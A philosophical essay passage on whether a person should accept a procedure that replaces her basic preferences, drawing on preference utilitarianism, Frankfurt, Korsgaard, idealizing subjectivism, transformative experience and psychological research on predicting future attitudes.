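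Anyone who gives weight to both earlier and later preferences also needs to specify which ones count when a man is about to swallow the pill because he mistakes it for a sweet. If we consult the preferences he will have if we do nothing, we have no reason to warn him, since he will be delighted. If we consult only those he has now, we have to ignore changes that will come with age whatever anyone does. Counting his present preferences together with those he will have in any case gives sensible answers to both problems. But then if a pill gave him an agonising craving, that new preference wouldn't count either. To object to that pill, we would have to treat new frustrations as bad without treating new satisfactions as good, and explain why.

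### Satisfying a preference or replacing it

The pill relies on an ambiguity in what it means to satisfy a preference. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a preference is satisfied when the world matches it, and that we can produce the match by changing either the world or the preference. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, we can give her an apple or make her want the banana. Preference utilitarianism tells us to maximise the overall satisfaction of preferences and is neutral between these methods.

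Replacing a preference is sometimes the right thing to do. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Later she wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants the sea. They can't afford both and won't travel separately, so it would be best if one of them came to prefer the other's choice.

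However, Zinke also describes a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, everyone connected to the machine will desperately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Nobody could be more satisfied, so preference utilitarians seem obliged to connect us all. They can't object that people have meta-preferences against such treatment, because the machine can change those first.

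Zinke considers a rule that would prevent the machine's use: satisfy people's actual preferences where possible, and replace them only where it is not. The rule permits the painting lessons but requires the cellist to refuse, since she can go on playing. Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this rule, because the natural justifications appeal to autonomy or to a person's identity, and preference utilitarians value only the satisfaction of preferences.

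A utilitarian can answer that the rule is a good one in practice, because people who manipulate others' desires usually misjudge what will satisfy them, and they destroy trust. In the imaginary cases, where none of this happens, the utilitarian can accept the conclusion and ask why existing preferences should have priority just because they came first. Someone who already enjoyed the sermons and the television would be just as unwilling to take a pill that replaced them with Sam and philosophy.

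In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) examines a more ambitious argument by the philosopher Richard Hare. Hare held that if I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical case, I must now have an equally strong preference about that case. On this view, Arneson could not dismiss the preferences he would have after the pill, because if he fully understood them, he would already share them. He would then have to weigh them against his other preferences according to their strength.

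Rabinowicz doubts the principle as it stands, because knowing that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist doesn't make him want to cause pain in that case. He also finds a gap in the argument Hare builds on it. Suppose he would like to cycle to a meeting, with a preference of strength 4, while two waiting students want him to drive, with preferences of strength 3 and 2. The utilitarian total for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he should drive. Imagining himself in each student's place gives him preferences against cycling, but only for cases in which he *is* that student. Cycling today frustrates neither of these preferences, so he doesn't yet have anything to weigh against his preference for cycling.

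Arneson's case has the same gap. He may now prefer that, if he ever becomes a man who lives for sermons and television, he should get plenty of both. Refusing the pill doesn't frustrate that preference, because he never becomes that man. To make it a reason to take the pill, the utilitarian must add that creating a preference in order to satisfy it does someone good, which a person who refuses the pill denies.

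## Reflective endorsement as the test

An average over earlier and later selves counts every preference, regardless of how the person acquired it or whether she has examined it. The cellist's love of music scores 8 even if she has never thought about it, and the chess player's 10 counts the same as if she had taken up chess on her own. Many philosophers give a preference authority only if the person would still endorse it after careful, informed reflection. By that standard, the cellist may accept the clinic's offer if she would endorse the change after such reflection.

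To endorse the exchange, the cellist must consider what she would lose and gain and then favour it, rather than be indifferent like the carrot lover.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (2005) describes how people can be absorbed in an experience while also standing back to observe it. They can then approve or disapprove of what they notice themselves feeling, and may want to remain the sort of person they observe or become a different one.

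In 1971 Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on the ability to have desires about one's own desires. A smoker's craving is a first-order desire, and the wish not to have it is a higher-order one. Frankfurt was most interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one they act on. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt holds that if the addict acts on it anyway, his will is not free. He uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has no view about which of its desires it should act on.

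Suppose the quartet's violist practises mainly because he craves applause, and he despises this in himself. If the clinic removed the craving, he would have the desires he wants to have. The cellist, by contrast, loves music and is glad that she does, so the narrow version of the procedure would leave her with a passion she does not want.

The broad version avoids this difficulty, because the clinic also replaces what she wants to want. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the same problem with hypnosis. If a hypnotist implants a second-order desire in you, you don't become free by bringing your other desires into line with it. Requiring a third-order desire doesn't help, because the hypnotist could implant that too, and the 2015 questioner faced the same problem with ever stronger pills. Frankfurt answered that the desires that count are the ones a person identifies with. According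 to the notes, he then has to explain what it means to identify with a desire, which was the original question.

It is also unclear why even a higher-order desire that nobody implanted should prevail. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, points out that a desire can be "higher", in that it is about another desire, without having more authority. The cellist may be ashamed of how much she enjoys playing sentimental encores, but perhaps her shame is only snobbery and she would do better to trust the enjoyment.

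The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) labels the accounts closest to Frankfurt's "coherentist". On these accounts, people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view, no matter how they came by it or how sensible it is, so the chess player governs herself as well as anyone does. Other philosophers add that a person must be able to respond to reasons, or to question and revise her own attitudes. They would say that someone whose schooling had destroyed this ability was under the control of her "programmers".

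The chess player fails this extra condition if no argument could change her devotion to chess, because the clinic then still controls her life. She meets it if she can reconsider as freely as she could before. The procedure has then changed only where her thinking starts, and nobody chooses their own starting point. But even if she governs herself perfectly well tomorrow, that gives the cellist no reason to want to become her.

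### Stepping back from a desire

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who develops Kant's ethics, gives reflection a larger role. In her view, other animals act on their desires, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. If we answer by pointing to a property of the desire or its object, we can ask why that property should matter. Korsgaard proposes that to call a desire a reason is just to say that it has withstood this scrutiny. If Korsgaard is right, the cellist has to step back from her wish to accept and see whether it survives, because no fact about chess will settle the matter for her.

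Korsgaard traces part of this idea to David Hume, who in her reading tested each of our ways of judging by applying it to itself. Hume thought that reasoning does badly on this test, because the longer we reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confident we become that it does. He thought our moral sense does well, because when we learn that it grows out of sympathy, we approve of it even more.

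Francis Hutcheson, from whom Korsgaard thinks Hume took the idea, had already responded to an objection to it. We approve of a moral sense that favours kindness and would deplore one that favoured malice, but this approval is trivial if it comes from the moral sense itself. Hutcheson answered that we can also judge the moral sense out of concern for other people or out of self-interest, though we always judge it from some point of view. The cellist can similarly consider the offer as a musician, then as the aunt of a girl with an audition in the spring, and then as someone who has to pay the rent. If she would refuse from all three positions, her refusal rests on more than a musician's fondness for music.

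Korsgaard thinks Hume should have asked people to endorse each motive as it arises, not just their dispositions in general. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew. The lawyer would loathe herself for destroying the later will, but she believes that people loathe such acts because they usually do harm, and this one would be secret and do only good. She is glad to be a person who hates injustice, yet she doesn't endorse the feeling in this case and would cure herself of it if she could.

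The cellist can make the reverse mistake. She may endorse being open to change because she has become a better person since she was nineteen, and conclude that she therefore endorses the procedure. In working notes on the subject, Catherine Brewer distinguishes the belief that changes in values are usually good from the belief that one should submit to a particular process of change. The cellist's happy memories of growing up support only the first belief, but she needs the second to endorse the procedure.

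Korsgaard adopts Kant's remedy, which is to ask, before acting on a motive, whether one could will acting on it as a law. She concedes that this leaves open how much the law must cover. Someone could make it a law to follow every passing desire, or to serve their own interests over a lifetime, and the law is the moral law only if it covers all rational beings. The chess player could make a law of her devotion to chess as easily as the musician could of her devotion to music, so the cellist can't use Kant's formula to decide which of them to be.

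### Being wrong about one's own values

On the view that Joe Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, what the cellist would value if she knew more and thought more clearly determines what is valuable for her. Something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of improvement. The "because" separates this view from moral realism. A realist can agree that a perfectly informed judge would value the right things, but thinks the judge is detecting value that was already there, whereas an idealizing subjectivist thinks the judge's attitudes make those things valuable.

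Carlsmith gives examples of the mistakes this view allows for. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but aliens built the puppy and it has no feelings. Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised she was trying to impress her friend Beatrice. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and he would give it away if he vividly imagined what saving them meant. Each wants something that they would not want after a suitable improvement, so each can be wrong even if no value exists independently of people's attitudes.

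Yudkowsky's version of the idea is "extrapolated volition". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the improvements he has in mind.

- **Knowledge.** A friend asks you for orange juice, and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. The cellist would likewise decide differently if she remembered her promise to her niece.
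- **Arguments.** Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. The cellist has never heard the best case for leaving music, or the best case for staying.
- **Self-understanding.** A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them. The cellist might find that she is sick of the first violinist and not of the cello.

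Yudkowsky adds two restrictions that apply to the clinic. First, a person must imagine improving the mind they have now, not the one a pill would give them, so the cellist must extrapolate from her mind as it is this evening, before the clinic changes it. Second, the arguments must not hack her brain. A superintelligence might find a pattern of spinning spirals that would change anybody's mind about anything. Yudkowsky excludes it by appealing to the distinction people would themselves accept between a valid argument and something that merely changes their minds.

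Lukas Gloor, who thinks moral realism is probably false, argues that someone like him can still be uncertain about his idealized values, meaning what he would value with perfect wisdom and information. He doesn't think the moral arguments that changed his mind moved his views at random. If they brought him closer to his idealized values, the changes were insights, and he need not count them as failures to preserve his goals.

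By the same standard, the contented torturer may be wrong to refuse the pill that would make him kind. But if he would still refuse it after hearing every argument and understanding his own motives, an idealizing subjectivist has to say he is not mistaken about his own values. Carlsmith accepts that a person could have perfectly consistent and horrible values, and thinks this follows immediately from the view.

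### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith doubts that there is a single answer to what a person would value if she knew everything. Nobody with a human brain could hold all the relevant information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" is indifferent to a meadow full of happy puppies and wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but he can't explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. He may have seen something precious, or his thinking may have gone wrong. Carlsmith has no independent standard for telling which, because galaxy Joe's attitudes are supposed to determine what is valuable for Carlsmith.

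The same doubt arises with less exotic improvements. Suppose a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who reads it will think it opened her eyes, while an altruist who has only heard about it may think it brainwashes people. Full information seems to include having read the book. The order in which someone hears the information may also matter. Suppose one cellist spends her first year of reflection with her old teacher and her second with the clinic's former patients, and another does the reverse. Both have heard everything by the end, yet they may disagree about whether to accept.

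It may be impossible to identify the correct way of reflecting without consulting her attitudes. More information would stop her from making practical mistakes, such as forgetting about her niece. But if facts alone can't determine what people should want for its own sake, as Carlsmith and many other anti-realists believe, she could know every fact and still not know how to settle a conflict between music and rest.

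She could instead reflect in whatever way she now thinks best. But this treats her current opinions about how to reflect as the one thing she can't be wrong about, and she may be torn about how to reflect too. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that the usual requirements of calm, time and full information are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are most emotional. Such a cellist would trust what she feels while playing more than what she concludes when calm, and it would be odd to call that a failure to reflect. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

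The agent could instead reflect in the way she would choose if she were already an ideal reasoner. This standard is circular and far too easy to satisfy. Carlsmith notes that someone could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips and into believing that the brainwashing was how he came to see the truth.

Perhaps most reasonable ways of reflecting lead to roughly the same conclusions. Carlsmith takes this hope seriously and thinks that even partial agreement is useful, since hardly any of his possible ideal selves will want to spend their lives eating bricks. In the cellist's case, all plausible versions of her may agree that she mustn't let her niece down but disagree with each other about music and chess. The test then works better for ruling changes out than for choosing among those that remain. She has a strong reason to refuse the procedure if no version of her that she would recognise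 as reflecting well endorses it, but if only some do, the test doesn't settle whether she should accept.

Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are advisers whom a person may choose to follow or ignore. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. Gloor reaches a similar position by considering how reflection ends. Some people reflect conservatively, guarding convictions they already hold, while others try to keep everything open. He thinks neither approach is best for everyone and almost nobody should take either to its extreme. Someone who keeps every question open may wait forever for an answer, because she still has to make up her mind however much time and information she has. If she never does, there may be no fact about what her idealized values are.

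### Who reflects, and when

Suppose the cellist and the chess player both reflect well. They have the same memories and intelligence, hear the same arguments, and understand their own motives. After comparing the two lives, the cellist endorses music and the chess player endorses chess.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, discusses this situation in machines that can modify themselves. If a machine with property X would want to keep X, and the same machine with property X′ would want to keep X′, the choice between X and X′ is a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. His main example is goals. Gandhi wants to remain Gandhi, and a machine that maximises paperclips wants to keep maximising them. A machine that is bad at physics will probably correct that fault as it becomes more capable, because the fault makes it worse at achieving its goals. But wanting paperclips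 doesn't make the machine worse at getting them, so it has no reason to change that goal.

We can't use self-endorsement to choose between two such value systems, just as we couldn't use it to choose between Gary and the Gandhi who had taken the pill. Hutcheson's malicious moral sense would also endorse itself if it approved of malice in moral senses as well as in people. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano proposes that designers could avoid the problem by building machines that defer to what humans would endorse on reflection. This may be good advice for designers, but it doesn't help the cellist, because she is the human doing the reflecting and wants to know which of her reflections to defer to.

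Brewer asks how one could tell whether a change in values was good, and adds, "By whose lights?" Brewer expects to acquire better values over time, yet hesitates to wave a wand and become that later person at once. These attitudes are consistent, because someone can believe that their values will probably improve on the grounds that they expect to change in response to arguments and experience, and the wand would remove that reason for confidence.

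A recent proposal puts the reflection at the end. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, are concerned with AI systems that shape what their users want, such as a recommender that turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They think such influence is unavoidable and propose limits on it. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, applies to the whole course of events τ, which includes everything that happened to the person and everything the person wanted along the way. It requires that

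D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where θ_T is the person's state of preference at the final time T, D is how dissatisfied they are with τ when they judge it from that state, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction one is prepared to allow. Kanwal and Tran want to avoid favouring the preferences of the moment. People later regret some things they enjoyed and are grateful for some things that cost them a great deal, and a system that attends only to present reactions will miss both.

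The same test can be applied to the clinic in place of the AI system. After the broad procedure, the final state of preference is that of a contented chess player, so D is 0 and the clinic passes. If the cellist refuses, she remains a contented musician, and D is again 0. Only the narrow procedure might fail, because she might regret it afterward. The clinic can therefore improve its score by changing her standards along with her tastes. Any approval that the change itself produces has this problem. The result also depends on when the test is applied. If the clinic restores her old self after a month, she will be delighted with the procedure at three weeks but may be furious at five weeks about the month she lost.

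This is only one of five limits, and Kanwal and Tran would not approve the clinic on this basis alone. They also limit how much and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, which is what the person would have wanted under some alternative course. Suppose the musician and the chess player are 10 units apart, the baseline is refusal, and we follow the cellist for thirty days.

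| What happens | Dissatisfaction on day 30 | Divergence from the baseline, added up over 30 days | Largest shift in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She has the broad procedure overnight | 0 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 10 |
| The clinic makes the same change gradually | 0 | 155 | 0.33 |

With a total allowance of 200 and a daily limit of 1, the overnight procedure exceeds both and the gradual one exceeds neither. Kanwal and Tran describe the daily limit as a cap on speed, but their formula limits the person's distance from the baseline at any moment. Under that formula, a limit of 1 would stop the gradual change on the fourth day. They leave open the size of the allowances and the choice of baseline, which for a pupil might be the influence of a human tutor.

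The cap on influence protects the cellist no matter how pleased she would be afterwards, which the final endorsement could not do. But it applies whether or not the change is good, so the torturer's kindness pill would exceed it too. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this difficulty and say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves things like addiction or violence.

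Their other limits are less useful here. A system must not worsen a person's factual errors, but the clinic is honest, so it does not. A system must also avoid setting a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, but a cellist torn between exhaustion and devotion has more inner conflict if she refuses the procedure than if she has it and wakes up wanting only chess. Finally, a system must keep a person's options open when nobody is sure what they want. This counts against an irreversible procedure if the cellist is hesitant, but much less so if she has made up her mind.

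One alternative is to require endorsement both before and after the change. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar criterion from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, under which a course of action qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. The procedure fails this criterion because the cellist, judging by her standards tonight, thinks it worse than refusing. Doing nothing always qualifies, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in real life it would often be the only option that did. Parents who followed the criterion could hardly send a reluctant child to school, for example.

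### The manner of the change

Since people can so easily endorse a value system by its own standards, some writers look instead at how a person moves from one value system to another. Franklin and colleagues argue that people's preferences about how their preferences form matter even when they like the result. They cite the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who regards influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

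The clinic does well by one of these standards and badly by the other. The chess player knows exactly why she loves chess, because she paid for the procedure that made her love it. But although the cellist used her capacity for reflective choice when she signed the form, the overnight procedure did not use it. If she believes passions ought to come through experience, the procedure goes against a preference she holds now. If she has always thought of her tastes as accidents and doesn't care how she acquires the next one, she may have no complaint about the method.

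Nora Ammann, who studies AI alignment, looks for a standard that doesn't depend on each person's opinion of the method. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable, and the essay series then distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes to them. Legitimacy here concerns only how a change comes about, so we can criticise a process without first deciding whether the new values are good.

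Ammann's examples all concern people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that his friend hears something in it that he is missing, so he listens attentively for weeks until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm shows Finley one jazz video after another, and a few weeks later Finley is going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's as illegitimate, and Finley's as somewhere in between. The difference is how far each person directs the process and can slow, stop or reverse it.

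The cellist chooses freely, as Daniel did, but what happens next is more like what happened to Elsa, who may also have gone to her first few meetings of her own accord. Once the cellist is asleep, she can't slow the procedure down or notice halfway through that she dislikes the direction it is taking. She also has nothing like Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial and indirect grasp of a value that one hopes to appreciate fully later. If the cellist had watched chess players in the park and felt that there was something in it for her, she could take lessons. At each stage she would know a little more about what chess offered her and have another chance to stop.

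Being able to stop can't be necessary in every case. One of Ammann's readers compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to halt, and a person might reasonably commit to such a crossing in advance. Ammann grants that the standard will sometimes forbid a good change. It would normally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann accepts this because the alternative is to let people impose any change they believe to be good. That is a strong reason to restrain the person who would press the button, but a weaker one to restrain the cellist, who would be changing only herself. Losing control matters for her mainly because she would lose chances to find out that she was wrong.

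### No wiser in the morning

People defer to a more reflective version of themselves because they expect that version to know more or reason better. Brewer distinguishes correcting factual errors and clarifying confused concepts from "deep" changes, in which something basic becomes different. A basic preference change is deep in this sense, and it gives the cellist no new fact, argument or insight into herself. So it is hard to see why the chess player's endorsement should correct the cellist's opinion, even if the chess player has thought about it carefully.

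The chess player knows what it is like to love chess, but she now has only memories of loving music, so she has gained one kind of acquaintance and lost another. The objection removes a reason for deferring to the later self, but it doesn't favour the cellist either, since she is no better informed than the chess player about anything else.

The objection would also go too far if it discredited every change in preference that comes without a new fact. Denny already knew that his $10,000 could save lives, and he only had to picture it. Most of us would trust what he wants afterwards more than what he wanted before. His change differs from the cellist's because he was attending to the people he could save, and if picturing them had not moved him, he would have bought the piano. The cellist would wake up loving chess whether or not there was any reason to love it.

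If the procedure can't supply the reflection, the cellist has to do it beforehand. She would need to search thoroughly for objections and know exactly which of her standards the clinic means to remove. She should hear from people who turned the clinic down as well as from its patients, and ask someone who thinks she is making a mistake to argue with her properly. She should also find out whether she still wants to leave music after a month's rest, and after a concert that went well. If the wish comes and goes with the first violinist's moods, it may be a reaction to the first violinist rather than a settled wish to leave music.

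She should be suspicious of persuasion that would have worked whatever the clinic was selling. Carlsmith notes that this test can't be decisive, because people also become attached to whichever town and family they happen to grow up in. But if reading the clinic's brochure could have persuaded her to favour counting gravel, then her favouring chess after reading it is poor evidence that she endorses chess.

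Her endorsement has to cover the method as well as the result. If she would be glad to love chess one day but would hate to get there overnight, she has endorsed a gradual change, such as through chess lessons, but not the procedure. If she does want the procedure, she can still ask for it in stages, or for a trial with a fixed end, so that the person who gave the endorsement can review it.

If she does all this and still wants to go ahead, she would have a reason to prefer the narrow version, which leaves her standards in place. If she endorses the exchange by her present standards and still holds them tomorrow, she can remember why she agreed and find the reasons as good as they were. The clinic doesn't need to remove those standards to secure her approval. It would need a separate argument for removing them, perhaps that one of them is a scruple she has long wanted to be rid of, as Korsgaard's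 lawyer wanted to be rid of her self-loathing. Without such an argument, the broad version adds only a guarantee that she will approve even if her reasons turn out to be bad.

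## How well people can predict their attitudes after a change

If the cellist chooses the narrow version of the procedure, she keeps her standards but loses the clinic's guarantee that she will approve. She then has to predict whether the chess player will be glad, much as people do before they emigrate or have a child. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can judge such a change beforehand, and psychologists have measured how inaccurate people's predictions about themselves are. Some of their findings bear on the prediction, and others on whether approval would be evidence that the change was good.

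### Deciding whether to become a vampire

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula has offered to make you a vampire. You have a few moments to decide and will never get another chance. You have toured castles in Romania and questioned his minions, who are charming and think the choice is easy. You text a friend for advice and discover he is already a vampire. Drinking blood used to disgust him, but he knows you well and is sure you will be very happy. He adds that you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one.

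Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, as with seeing colour for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a core preference or the person's sense of who they are. A transformative experience is both, and Paul thinks that having a child, joining the military and emigrating can be examples. Even a woman who knew exactly how likely she was to find motherhood joyful or stressful might not know what that joy or stress would be like.

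Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's argument in numbered premises, which reduce to these:

1. Some choices are about whether to have an epistemically transformative experience.
2. A choice is rational only if the person's preferences rest on information about the outcomes.
3. People normally get this information by imagining what each outcome would be like for them.
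4. Nobody can imagine an epistemically transformative experience well enough to do this.
5. People who rely on statistics or advice instead can have rational preferences, but not authentic ones.
6. So nobody can make these choices both rationally and authentically.

Friedman doubts several of these premises. Under standard decision theory, people should act on whatever coherent preferences they have, however they came by them, so the second premise is Paul's own addition. Against the fourth, Friedman argues that a person lacks only the exact feel of the experience beforehand, and that people can rationally prefer to avoid being mauled by a shark without knowing exactly how it feels. Friedman also can't see why a person who has always badly wanted a child should be alienated from the decision to have one just because they didn't reach it by imagining parenthood.

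The cellist may be better able to predict her attitudes after the change than someone talking to Dracula. She has never loved chess, but after thirty-four years of practice she knows what it is like to be devoted to something difficult. She may find it harder to imagine hearing the Bach suites and not caring.

Even if Paul is right, the cellist could predict her approval. If every musician who has had the procedure is glad of it, she can expect to be glad too, even if she can hardly picture her new life. But she couldn't understand beforehand what she would be approving of, so she would be in a poor position to say whether it deserved her approval.

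Paul proposes that people instead choose by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This could give the cellist a reason to accept even if she cannot predict whether she will like the result. But she would have to want the discovery for its own sake, and her niece would still lose her coach.

### Asking people who have already changed

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that parenthood can be imagined beforehand. She had sometimes felt parental towards her sister, who is seven years younger, and had loved a close friend's baby. When she had a child of her own, loving it felt much as she had imagined. One such case refutes the claim that nobody can know in advance, but it doesn't show how many people can.

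Harman also argues that a person can make a rational choice without being able to imagine the result. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, they don't seem deluded, and their lives look more fulfilling than before. You can then know that the box is worth opening without having any idea what is in it. Similarly, a woman called Cecile can't imagine the devotion or exhaustion that parents describe, but she can ask both parents and people who have lived long lives without children what they have gained and lost.

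But people who have had the experience may no longer judge it neutrally. In an earlier version of the vampire story, which Paul told to an audience in *The Transformative Experience* (2014), all your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say it is the best thing ever. The later version raises the possibility that Dracula's kiss has twisted their desires. Their agreement would make it easy to predict that you will approve too, but like approval after the broad procedure, it would be poor evidence that the change was good.

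Harman recognises a milder form of this problem, since a parent's praise of parenthood may express only love for their own child. She suggests asking for the parent's reasons. Cecile should discount the praise if the main reason is that the parent would otherwise not have had their son, but she can rely on it if the parent has thought about what they gained and lost by having a child and how they would have lived without one.

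This remedy should work well with patients who had the narrow procedure and kept their old standards, but badly with those who had the broad one. For the second group, the cellist would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the patients' opinions, the kind available in Harman's box example. She could find out whether they still see their friends and can pay the rent, and ask people who knew them before the procedure.

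Paul and a colleague, Xie, are also surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation. They want to know whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach. If most do, that would support Paul's claim about the limits of prediction, but it would not show that having a child was a good decision, because people can also learn something profound from a mistake.

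### The end-of-history illusion

People often fail to expect even ordinary changes in what they care about. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main studies, they randomly assigned participants either to predict how much they would change over the next ten years or to report how much they had changed over the last ten. They then compared each age group's predictions with the reports of people ten years older. For example, the predictions of 30-year-olds and the reports of 40-year-olds both covered the years from 30 to 40.

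At every age tested, people predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the past ten. This was true of personality (7,519 people), of the importance people gave to basic values such as security and success (2,717), and of their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday (7,130). The gap in values and preferences narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty.

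Another 170 people, in two groups, said how much they would pay to see a band perform. The first group would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The second group would pay an average of $80 to see, in the coming week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

To check whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely each person's two sets of answers agreed, with a higher figure meaning less change. Agreement was 0.52 in the survey. In their own sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. By this measure, people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However,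 the survey and their own sample involved different people and different questionnaires.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) instead questioned the same people twice. The two surveys were a year apart for 155 college students and four months apart for 203 graduating students. In the first, the students predicted their later answers about their personality and values, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones. They predicted slightly less change than they later recalled, as in the original studies. But their answers actually changed much more than they had predicted, by 0.72 standard deviations, and also more than they recalled, by 0.51.

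The direction of the change mattered more. In the year-long study, students rated themselves from 0 to 100 on five traits, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability. Molouki and colleagues treated a higher average as an improvement, after checking with a separate sample that people generally see it as one.

| Students in the year-long study | Average change they predicted | Average change in their ratings |
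|---|---|---|
| Those whose ratings fell | +3.6 | −12.3 |
| Those whose ratings rose | +7.7 | +13.1 |

The two groups were almost equal in size, so on average the students expected to improve by nearly 6 points but improved by less than 1. The students who declined had also expected to improve.

Part of the shortfall in predicted change may come from random variation in questionnaire answers. If a student who has not changed marks 60 one year and 65 the next, the difference counts as real change, though nobody could have predicted it. Of the six measures in the two studies, only a ten-item personality scale failed to show the general pattern. When people took that scale twice in two weeks, their scores correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the five-item scale, so the ten-item scale probably contained less of this noise.

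People are sometimes right to expect stability. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change in either trait. This pattern roughly matches a meta-analysis of how these traits actually develop.

The difference between remembered and expected change also appears outside Europe and America. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found it in both Japan and the United States, where they analysed data on about 5,000 middle-aged people and then recruited about 1,600 more. Young (2021) reports in *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* that the difference was larger among Americans, who also tended to think worse of their past selves. Haas and Omura had no measurements of how much these people really changed.

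The illusion makes it harder to predict later approval, because people who expect to keep their current standards also expect to judge by them. It affects the cellist's prediction about refusing the procedure more than her prediction about accepting it, because the clinic has told her exactly how the procedure will change her. If she refuses, she is likely to assume that she will love music as much at fifty as she does at forty, and so to be too confident that she will always be glad she refused.

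None of these studies shows whether the changes were good. Someone who would now pay only $80 to see a band they once adored may have developed better taste, or may no longer listen carefully enough to appreciate good music.

### Predicting how it will feel

The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used the term "projection bias" for people's general tendency to overestimate how much their future preferences will resemble their present ones. For example, when Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, hungry workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy one, even if it would arrive just after lunch. The cellist might make the same mistake if she consulted the clinic at the end of an exhausting tour, because she would imagine her later self enjoying the rest she wants now.

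Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, has found that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their happiness. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors overestimated how much getting tenure would affect their happiness years later. Linda Levine and colleagues later argued that some of this error comes from how the questions are worded. People asked to predict how they will feel after an event may instead predict how they will feel *about* it, but afterwards they report how they feel in general. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the bias also appears in studies without this ambiguity.

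Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that measured the same people repeatedly, which most such studies lack. In the survey, 2,390 American adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions about nine years apart. On the second occasion, they also predicted their rating ten years later. Average satisfaction hardly changed over the whole period, but younger and middle-aged adults had expected theirs to rise, and older adults had expected theirs to fall.

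About 38 per cent of people accurately predicted how much their life satisfaction would change, 26 per cent expected too much change and 36 per cent expected too little. Harris and Busseri conclude that the end-of-history illusion does not describe life satisfaction, since most people were accurate or expected too much change, but underestimating change was still more common than overestimating it. On average, young people's predictions were too optimistic and old people's were too pessimistic.

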